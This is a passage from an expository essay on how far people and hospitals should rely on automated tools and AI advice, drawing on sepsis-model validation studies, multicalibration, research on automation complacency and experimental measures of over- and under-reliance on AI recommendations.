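| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its claim was roughly right, and two of the systems did better than it had claimed. The original model scored only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. But a hospital still could not simply use another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its cases.

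The 60% figure covers only some sepsis cases. The revised model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so flagging 60% of the rest means flagging about 42% of all cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the revised model silently, meaning that it scored patients but clinicians never saw the scores. Hospitals could have tested the first version the same way. The test covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The area under the curve was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases.

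The overall figure is higher because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank someone well enough to go home below someone seriously ill. A doctor on a ward has to distinguish between patients who are all ill, so one who relied on the 0.89 figure would trust the model too much.

### How an average hides a mistake

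The area under the curve is not the probability that an alert is right, so we can't use it in Coleman's rule. The tool that is right 95 times in 100 shows more clearly how a mixed group of cases affects a decision. A right answer still gains 10 and a wrong one loses 100, so following the tool is worthwhile only if it is right more than 90.9% of the time. Suppose it answers 900 ordinary questions and 100 unusual ones.

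| Cases | Right answers | Accuracy | Gains | Losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 882 | 98% | 8,820 | 1,800 | +7,020 |
| 100 unusual | 68 | 68% | 680 | 3,200 | −2,520 |
| All 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 9,500 | 5,000 | +4,500 |

Someone who can recognise the unusual cases would do better to ignore the tool in them, keeping 7,020 instead of 4,500. Following the tool in an unusual case loses 25.2 on average, so it is a mistake even in the 68 cases where the tool's answer turns out to be right. Being able to recognise unusual cases would be worth up to 2.52 per question.

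The unusual cases make up a tenth of the questions but account for 32 of the 50 errors. If an investigator knows only that the tool gave a wrong answer, there is a 64% chance that the case was unusual. This is a good reason to check whether a failure came from a group of cases on which the tool is less accurate before blaming bad luck.

### The reference class problem

In the example, every case belongs to one of two groups, but real patients belong to many groups at once, and the probability may differ from group to group. This is the reference class problem, which goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it.

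In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) illustrates this with Emily, a 20-year-old white woman to whom an algorithm has given a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. All four figures are correct, but someone deciding what to do about Emily can't use them all.

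Narrow groups contain few people, which limits the obvious approach of using the narrowest one. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that an insurer that took account of everything it knew about a customer would have too few similar customers to learn from. If the tool's accuracy on unusual questions is 68%, an estimate based on ten such questions will typically be about 15 percentage points too high or too low.

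Searching through narrow groups also turns up false patterns. Suppose the tool is equally accurate on every kind of question, and a critic divides its past answers into 1,000 groups of ten. About 12 of those groups will contain three or more errors by chance. If the harmful answer is in one of them, the critic can say that the tool was at most 70% accurate on such questions and that the user should have known.

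### Calibration within many groups

A predictor that is calibrated overall may still give probabilities that are too high for one group and too low for another. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so they could include cancer patients, people over 70 and everyone admitted through the emergency department.

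To state it exactly, let S be one of the groups and let S_v be the members of S to whom the predictor gives probability v. The predictor is calibrated on S, to within a tolerance α, if

|v − average true probability in S_v| ≤ α

for each value v, apart from values that it gives to very few people. It is multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the collection. Since nobody can observe the true probabilities, the method estimates their average from how often the event happened.

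Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to build such a predictor. Their algorithm looks for cases within a group that share a prediction v but whose average outcome is too far from v. It moves those predictions towards the average and repeats until it finds no more such cases. Suppose a predictor gives every answer from the tool a 95% chance of being right. Within the unusual group the average is 68%, so the algorithm lowers those predictions to 68%. The other predictions are then too low, so it raises them to 98%. The Brier score improves from 0.0475 to 0.0394, and following Coleman's rule now leads to the right decision for both groups.

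The method needs enough data on each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a bound on the number of examples required. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it increases eightfold if the smallest group shrinks to a quarter of its size. Computing time can also grow in proportion to the number of groups.

Researchers have since extended the idea. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) covers predictions of several related features at once, such as an average and the spread around it. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites work in which multicalibrated predictors adapt to a new population without retraining, if it is similar enough to the old one. This would help a hospital whose patients differ from those a vendor used, but the hospital would still need a local test to find out whether the populations were similar enough.

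Multicalibration also suggests an answer to the critic with 1,000 groups. Suppose an auditor waits for the results and then presents a group that did better than the algorithm predicted. The algorithm may have underestimated the group, or its members may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the algorithm responsible only for groups it could have identified efficiently from the data it had. Dawid's rule for testing weather forecasters excludes the same kind of hindsight, because a critic must select each day before knowing whether it rained.

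### Why one patient still has no true probability

No finite list of groups can determine the right figure for Emily. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, since a critic can always form a group from the people an imperfect predictor got wrong. Adding groups to the list may make the predictions more accurate, but it does not show which group is right for her.

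Two models can pass all the same tests and still disagree about her. Roth and colleagues show how to reduce such disagreements. If two models differ substantially about many people, one can find a large group for which their average predictions differ and check how often the event happened in that group. At least one model's average must be wrong. Correcting that model makes it more accurate, and repeating the process makes the two agree about almost everyone.

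They may still agree on something false. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, the true probability of rain on each day is 0 or 1, but the weather records of the two worlds would look the same. John's case was like the second world, because something in his blood made his death certain even though the best available estimate was 1%.

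Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two models still disagree. He has little reason to care that the models agree about everyone else. They reply that such people are rare enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. A hospital could likewise ask a senior doctor to examine any patient about whom two sepsis models disagreed. This would help Kasey, but it would not establish his probability.

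Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, doubts that an individual case has a single true probability. He argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which selects facts about a case and turns them into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data about women with her genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently might have given her another figure. In Höltgen's view, probabilities are useful because they add up to the number of events that will happen in a set, without identifying which ones.

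A thousand predictions of 95% add up to 950 right answers, so someone using them would correctly calculate that following the tool every time gains 4,500. But that person would also expect 855 right answers to the 900 ordinary questions, when the real number is 882. They would calculate that following the tool only on ordinary questions gains 4,050, and would reject that policy, although it actually gains 7,020. The 95% figure is good enough for choosing between always and never following the tool, but not for choosing when to follow it.

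A hospital can therefore judge its figures by the decisions it has to make, even if no patient has a single true probability. If it uses an alert differently for cancer patients, or could easily do so, it needs to know how well the alert works for them. If it has enough cases to find out but doesn't check, and a cancer patient dies, it is responsible for having trusted the alert too much. It isn't responsible for failing to foresee a group that a reviewer put together afterwards from the patients who died.

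## An operator who misses a failure of the automation

A hospital can test an alert once and then decide how far to rely on it. People who supervise automatic equipment, such as pilots and ships' officers, have to decide again every few seconds, because each look at the equipment takes attention away from something else. They can miss a failure without having trusted the equipment too much, although investigators often blame complacency, which suggests excessive trust.

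### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engines for malfunctions. The routine missed some of the malfunctions, and the person was supposed to notice and step in.

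For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at spotting its failures. They caught about 33% of them, compared with about 82% for the others.

In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task. People caught failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability, so the signals were clear enough to anyone who was looking. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency, and described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

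Some people in the constant condition had an automated routine that missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, and they had the most to gain from watching it. If they relaxed too, they must have been responding to how steady the automation was rather than how good it was.

It is also unclear whether some people are complacent by nature. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust and reliance, cite another 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who gave participants a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

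### What a missed signal proves

*Attention and complacency* (2000), by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, argues that missing a failure doesn't prove an operator was complacent, and that a researcher must show the operator checked less often than was optimal. Someone with several tasks can't watch one gauge all the time, so even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some signals. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

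Suppose a failure shows on a gauge for ten seconds and can begin at any moment. An operator who glances at the gauge every 20 seconds will catch half of these failures, and one who glances every 30 seconds will catch a third, about the same share as people with constant automation caught in 1993. The detection rate doesn't show whether every 30 seconds is often enough, because that depends on how much worse the operator would fly if they looked more often.

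The comparison between the two groups is harder to dismiss. Both had the same tasks, but the group with changing automation caught more than twice the share of failures. If that group flew just as well, the people with constant automation could have caught more failures without flying worse, and were watching too little. If that group flew worse, it may have been watching too much. Deciding between these requires the scores on all the tasks and some way of weighing them against each other.

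In a 2003 paper, Moray classified operators by how often they check the automation. An operator who checks less often than is optimal is complacent, one who checks more often is sceptical, and one who checks at the optimal rate is "eutactic". All three can miss a failure, but only the complacent operator has trusted the system too much.

An operator can look at the right moment and still miss the failure. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry on an aviation safety website, notes that detection also depends on how clearly the signal stands out and how much evidence a person wants before acting. It also notes that writers have equated complacency with overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness. Critics object that this replaces one label with another and makes a diagnosis of complacency almost impossible to disprove.

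Investigators often cite complacency. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined track-worker accidents and incidents going back to 2005, it classed 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity". Aerossurance suspects that the term may have been a convenient label, but also describes a case in which investigators had a more definite finding. In May 2015, a team working on the railway near Bessacarr, in Doncaster, had a near miss with a train. They had walked back from the site safely earlier without having the line closed, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. An investigator can identify that decision and the poor reason for it without relying on the outcome.

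### What a check is worth

To say how often someone should check, we need to know what a check costs and what it prevents. Until now, the user of the tool that is right 95 times in 100 has had no way to check its answers. Suppose the user can now make a check that catches every error and costs c. Following the tool without checking still yields pG − (1 − p)L on average. A user who checks follows only the right answers and yields pG − c. Checking is therefore better when

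(1 − p)L > c

The gain G drops out because the user collects it on every right answer either way. With a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and a check that costs 2, the averages per use are:

| Chance the tool is right | Most a check is worth | Follow without checking | Check, then follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 9.89 | 7.99 |

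When the tool's reliability is 0.95, the user should check. A user who doesn't gives up 3 per use and is at fault, even if they know the reliability exactly.

At a reliability of 0.999, the user should not check, and will therefore follow a wrong answer about once in 1,000 uses. The user has no way of knowing which answer to check, and checking all 1,000 would cost 2,000 to prevent a loss of 100. Following the wrong answer looks like negligence only in hindsight, when it is clear that one check costing 2 would have prevented the loss.

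How much an operator should check a tool depends on the stakes as well as the tool's reliability. If an error costs a million instead of 100, a check is worth 1,000 even when the tool is right 99.9% of the time. A pilot should keep watching even an excellent autopilot. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. Even if the autopilot had a good record, the pilots had too much to lose to leave it unwatched.

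Real checks also miss errors. If a check catches only 60% of errors and never rejects a right answer, it is worth 3 at a reliability of 0.95. That is more than the 2 it takes to run, so the user should still check, but about two errors in every 100 uses will get through. When one does, the user hasn't misjudged the tool or the value of checking.

Checking can also make a poor tool useful. With the tool that is right 80 times in 100, a user loses an average of 12 per use by following it unchecked, but gains 6 by checking each answer, after subtracting 2 for the check. Without checks, the user would do better to ignore this tool, so a check is worth up to 8, the average gain per use from its right answers. Including checks adds the monitoring that Harvey James found missing from Coleman's model.

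In the 1993 simulation, glancing at the engines could interfere with a person's tracking and fuel management. When monitoring was the only task, a glance interfered with almost nothing, so people could watch all the time. Even sensible operators would have caught fewer failures once they had other work to do, so the difference between the two experiments is not in itself evidence of complacency.

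### Looking for the optimum

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than people in the other conditions, but their monitoring improved over time. Growing complacency should have made it worse as they got used to the automation. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, Bagheri and Jamieson found poor monitoring, but they doubted that complacency explained it.

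Their model also implied that the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is. In the table above, by contrast, a check is worth less as the tool improves. Which result applies depends on the operator's goal. If a failure is visible for ten seconds and the operator must catch every one, the operator has to look at least every ten seconds, no matter how rare failures are. If the harm from a missed failure can be weighed against the effort of looking, rarer failures justify fewer looks. A pilot told to "monitor the engines" may not know which goal the airline has in mind.

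A judge can often establish complacency without knowing the exact optimal rate of checking. If the downside of a check is somewhere between 1 and 4 and its benefit is 5, skipping it was a mistake. SKYbrary reports the view that nobody can establish complacency, because nobody can define the optimal rate. That goes too far, but the objection is much stronger when the downside and the benefit are close together, or when nobody has any idea of the downside.

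Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey returned to the dispute in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They kept the term "complacency" but attributed it to operators with several tasks shifting their attention away from the automated one. They found it in both experts and novices. Some of the experiments they reviewed recorded eye movements. Others used simulations where people had to call up particular readings to verify a computer's diagnosis, so researchers could count the readings each person skipped.

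This is much better evidence than a missed signal because it concerns the checking itself, but it doesn't show how much checking was optimal. Someone who skips a reading has not fully verified the diagnosis, but full verification is not always worthwhile. Given the figures in the table, an operator whose tool is right 99.9% of the time would be right to skip every reading.

Writers now also apply the term "complacency" to AI tools. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an article in the design magazine UXmatters, defines it as checking less because one believes the system doesn't require it. In its example, a programmer accepts a security fix because the AI has been right 99% of the time, and doesn't notice that the fix will also create a performance bottleneck. The programmer's belief that no check was needed would be correct if, for example, an error were 50 times as bad as having to do a review,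 because a 1% chance of error would then be less bad than the review. But the 99% may describe only how often the AI's fixes make the program secure. The programmer would then have no figure for how often they slow it down.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See have terms for mistakes like the programmer's. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. People base this attitude on their beliefs about the automation's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

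Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes a person's intentions, and those intentions may lead to reliance. But operators sometimes lack the time to switch on automation they trust, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do.

Lee and See describe how well trust matches the automation in terms of calibration, resolution and two kinds of specificity.

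| Property | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The level of trust matches what the automation can do | Someone trusts a 95% tool as if it were right 99% of the time |
| Resolution | Differences in capability produce equally large differences in trust | Someone trusts 70% and 95% tools almost equally |
| Functional specificity | Trust follows the capability of each function or mode | Someone trusts an autopilot to land because it cruises well |
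| Temporal specificity | Trust follows changes over time and between situations | Someone trusts a navigation system as much as ever after its signal drops out |

Lee and See call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. But trust can be at the right level on average and still lack resolution or specificity. If three displays are right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time, someone who expects each to be right 83% of the time is calibrated for the set as a whole, but their trust has no resolution. A forecaster who always states the base rate has the same defect. A hospital that trusted its sepsis alert equally for every kind of patient lacked specificity.

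*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) used the same three levels of reliability. Ninety-six participants monitored three automated displays. They were about equally good at detecting failures on each, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly evenly. The researchers concluded that people monitoring several displays tend to trust the system as a whole instead of judging each part separately. Participants also did worse when they were busier, and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

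Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too. If a person loses 100 points for each error, a check that catches every error saves an average of 30 points on the least reliable display, 15 on the middle one and 5 on the most reliable. If each check loses them 3 points, they should check all three displays equally, but if it loses them 10, they should leave the most reliable display alone. Equal attention therefore shows poor resolution only if we know that the penalty for checking was high enough to make unequal attention better.

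### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See took their terms for inappropriate reliance from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who defined misuse as over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. For example, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on people's performance.

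They say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the problem was. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off on 1% of flights without one. Only about 9% of its alarms will be genuine. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm may have judged its accuracy correctly, but whether they should ignore it depends on how disruptive it is to investigate an alarm and how harmful it is to miss a fault.

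In Lee and See's diagram, overtrust leads to misuse, distrust leads to disuse, and calibrated trust leads to appropriate use. Comparing the value of a check with its cost shows that these links don't always hold. A user who knows that the tool is right 95% of the time but skips a check that costs 2 has calibrated trust and still relies on the tool too much. Another user, who thinks the tool is right 99.9% of the time when the true figure is 99%, overtrusts it but is right to skip the check, which would be worth only 1. The second user's mistake would start to matter if the check cost less or an error cost more.

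Disputes about operators often confuse these two faults. An airline could address the second by giving its pilots better information about the equipment. That wouldn't help pilots with the first fault, who already have the right figure. They would need a clearer idea of when checking is worthwhile, or a display that takes less time to check. If an organisation expects its staff to catch a failure that happens once in 1,000 uses, but gives them so much other work that checking isn't worthwhile, the fault is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

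### Whether one failure can show miscalibration

Automation that is right 99.9% of the time sometimes fails, so a single failure doesn't show that an operator's trust was miscalibrated. It does disprove the belief that the automation never fails, but that belief was too strong even before the failure, as was certainty about Jill's drug.

A single failure also can't show poor resolution or poor functional specificity. Detecting those requires comparing how much an operator trusts several systems or functions with how well each performs. A missed failure isn't a direct measure of the operator's trust either, since people also miss failures because they are busy or the signal is faint.

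The operator may still have good reason to behave differently afterwards. Suppose the tool's sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of being broken, and the tool is right 99.9% of the time when the sensor works but only half the time when it is broken. Before any error, a check is worth about 0.15, less than the 2 it requires, so the operator is right to skip it. After one error, the chance that the sensor is broken rises to about one in three, and the chance that the next answer is wrong to about 17%. A check is now worth about 17. Starting to check at this point shows good temporal specificity and doesn't imply that the operator should have checked before.

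This works only if the user finds out about the error. In some jobs, errors cause damage that nobody notices for a long time, so a user who never checks will keep trusting a broken tool. The rule for when to check omits this because it assumes that p is known and constant. Checking one answer in 50 would cost only 0.04 per use and would eventually reveal that something had changed. So even at 0.999, an occasional check may be worthwhile for what the user learns about the tool, although checking every answer is not.

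The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the stronger the evidence against the operator. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Suppose they had checked the ship's position every hour, and each check had an independent 20% chance of revealing the problem. The chance of missing it all 24 times would be about 0.5%. An investigator who knew only this could reasonably conclude that the crew had checked too seldom, or had relied on checks that all shared the same weakness.

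## People who follow an AI's wrong advice in experiments

Researchers who study AI advice can learn what a person would have answered without it, whereas accident investigators can seldom tell what a crew would have done without the automation. In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees an AI's recommendation, and then answers again. The researchers know the right answer, so they can tell whether each change of mind was an improvement. Psychologists first used this design to study advice from other people, calling the person who decides the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor".

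In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person read 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every correct decision, on top of a fixed payment. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

Schemmer and colleagues excluded cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether someone relied on advice they already agreed with. That leaves four possible results.

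| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They combined these into two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

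RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RAIR is how often people accept right advice after starting with a wrong answer, and RSR is how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both.

People who saw only the verdict switched from a wrong answer to right advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR) and kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (the RSR). So they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it may show only that they seldom changed their minds. With the highlighted words, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. That eight-point gap is better evidence that they could tell the difference, though each figure has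 a standard error of about three points.

### Three wrong answers in a hundred

Suppose a person answers 100 two-choice questions. The person gets 60 right and the AI gets 95 right. Their errors are independent, and the person has no way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 57 | 3 |
| **Person wrong** | 38 | 2 |

The person and the AI disagree in 41 cases, and the AI is right in 38 of those, or about 93%. Someone who always follows the AI gets 95 answers right instead of 60. No other policy would do better on average, because nothing distinguishes the three cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong from the other 38.

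This person's RAIR is 38/38, or 1, but their RSR is 0/3, or 0. All three errors count as over-reliance, which was possible only in those three cases.

The person could reduce the over-reliance only by following the AI less often. Someone who follows it in a randomly chosen fraction f of the disagreements will have, on average, an RAIR of f, an RSR of 1 − f and 60 + 35f right answers. Following it in half of them reduces the expected number of over-reliance errors from 3 to 1.5, but also reduces right answers from 95 to 77.5.

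Schemmer and colleagues accept most of this. They say if all of an AI's errors are random, people should always follow it when its average performance is better than theirs, and never when it is worse. They set this case aside as relatively simple and designed their measures for tasks where many errors have a pattern people might notice.

They also say the two scores aren't enough to determine whether reliance is appropriate, because the level required depends on the goal. If the goal is performance, they call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Their participants did not achieve this. In the worked example nobody could, because the AI alone already reaches the highest available score, 95.

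### Two identical loan files

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term "outcome-graded reliance" for the common standard that people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld object that people can't know whether they met this standard until they see the result. They ask whether it was inappropriate for a patient to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky.

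They also describe two loan applications with identical features. The AI gives the same advice on both, for example that the applicant is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so a lender who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other.

The first objection is less serious than it looks, because researchers grade answers once they know the results, and people often learn later that an act had a fault they couldn't have seen. Objectivists about right and wrong, such as those Graham defends, would accept that. The loan files are a bigger problem. To earn a good grade on both, the lender would have to accept one application, reject an identical one, and guess correctly which to accept. Better judgement can't improve the lender's grade, so the grade doesn't measure judgement.

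Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts people as relying on an AI appropriately if they accept its advice when they can expect it to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. Fok and Weld imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, following the AI is clearly appropriate, even if its advice later proves wrong. By the same reasoning, the person who got 95 answers right relied on the AI appropriately in all 100 cases.

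Outcome grades can also be high when performance is poor. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but explains itself so well that people can always tell when it is right. Avery is right 80% of the time without help and Blake 50%. Both accept the AI's right answers and otherwise decide for themselves, which brings Avery to 82% and Blake to 55%. Both get almost perfect outcome grades for their reliance, although Blake is still wrong 45% of the time.

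### What the expectation may rest on

Strategy grading requires an expectation, and Fok and Weld list several kinds of information on which it could rest.

The simplest basis for deciding whether to follow an AI is past performance. If the AI has been right more often than the person, the person should defer to it, even without knowing anything about the case at hand. This policy can be as accurate as the better of the two, but never more accurate.

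A person can also use the features of the case to decide whether to rely on a system. A camera's automatic exposure usually works, but it can go wrong in unusual scenes such as snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there.

The advice itself can also help a person judge whether it is likely to be right. Someone who knows that an AI almost never gives false positives can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones.

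Finally, the AI may explain its answer. Fok and Weld argue that this rarely helps unless the explanation lets the person verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the path much faster than they could solve the maze. Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results. In the five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. When an explanation makes an answer easier to check, checking is worthwhile more often.

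Whether following the AI counts as over-reliance can depend on which information is used to judge it. Suppose four of the 41 disagreements in the worked example concern an unusual kind of question that the person can recognise, and the person is right in three of them. Someone who goes only by past performance should follow the AI in all four. Someone who also considers the kind of question should override it in all four, and will get 97 answers right instead of 95. Always following the AI is therefore appropriate when judged by past performance alone, but is over-reliance when the kind of question is taken into account.

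Fok and Weld do not specify which information a person should have used. A researcher might count only what the person noticed, everything on the screen, or everything the person could have worked out from earlier cases. This is the reference class problem again. If the information included the result itself, strategy grading would become outcome grading. In an experiment, it is reasonable to count only what is on the screen, because the researchers control what appears there.

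People with a sensible strategy may also do worse if they misjudge their own accuracy compared with the AI's, as Fok and Weld warn. Their rule, to rely on whichever party is more likely to be right, also doesn't account for the stakes. A lender who gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 100 from a default should refuse an applicant with a 15% chance of defaulting, even though the AI is probably right that this applicant will repay.

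### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes account of both the stakes and the available information by comparing participants with an imaginary rational person in the same experiment. This person sees the question, the participant's first answer and the AI's advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right in a case like this, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff.

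Here are the quantities they use, with values for the example that includes four unusual disagreements. Each right answer is worth one point.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which someone follows the AI | 37/41 for the rational person |
| Rational baseline, R₀ | Score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better | 95 |
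| Rational benchmark, R | Score of the rational person, who decides case by case | 97 |
| Constrained benchmark, Rᵐ | Best score possible at the participant's own reliance level | Varies |
| Behavioural performance, B | The participant's actual score | Varies |

Over-reliance now means having a higher reliance level than the rational person, and under-reliance means having a lower one. Neither can be read off a single answer. The participant's shortfall then splits into two parts:

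Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. The three participants below show the difference.

| Participant | Disagreements in which they follow the AI | Score, B | Best score at that level, Rᵐ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
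| Always follows the AI | 41 | 95 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Overrides it on four ordinary questions | 37 | 91 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 60 | 60 | 18.5 | 0 |

The second participant follows the AI exactly as often as the rational person does, but overrides it on the wrong four questions. This participant needs to learn which questions the AI gets wrong. Better information about its overall accuracy wouldn't help, because they already rely on it to the right extent.

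If there are no unusual questions, the baseline and the benchmark are both 95, so the formulas divide by zero, but the losses are still meaningful before the division. Someone who follows the AI at random in half the disagreements loses 17.5 points, all from following it too rarely. Under outcome grading, the same person has an RAIR and an RSR of 0.5, so they seem to over-rely and under-rely equally.

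Guo and colleagues think confusions like this have misled researchers. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow it too rarely. Yet researchers who apply the outcome definition to such experiments often report that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

One of the experiments they reanalysed was published by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021. People answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw explanations. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI would have done alone, but the explanations didn't improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much, because the explanations improved their answers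 when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than a rational person would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They concluded that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, which is a different task from adjusting how much they trust it in general.

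They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI was much more accurate than the participants, as in the worked example. The rational person gained little from seeing the participants' own answers, and participants generally scored below someone who always followed the AI. Guo and colleagues thought the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

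The benchmark is hard to estimate when almost every case is unique, as reviews and exam questions tend to be, because the data can't show how often the AI is right in identical cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as if the rational person could have predicted them. This credits the rational person with hindsight, so some of the discrimination loss may consist of errors nobody could have avoided. They acknowledge that this estimate is an upper bound, and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together.

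### How researchers grade reliance now

Most researchers still judge reliance by its outcome. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice and sorted them by the view of reliance each was based on.

| View | Studies | How it grades an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 10 | By whether people end up with the right answer, given right or wrong advice |
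| Appropriateness | 10 | By RAIR and RSR, where the first answer and the advice differ |
| Dominance | 2 | By whether the AI's influence on the final answer was beneficial or detrimental |

All of these views depend on whether the advice or the final answer was right, not on what the person could have expected. They can still lead to different classifications of the same case. If the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, this is over-reliance under the traditional view and detrimental reliance under the dominance view, while the appropriateness view excludes it.

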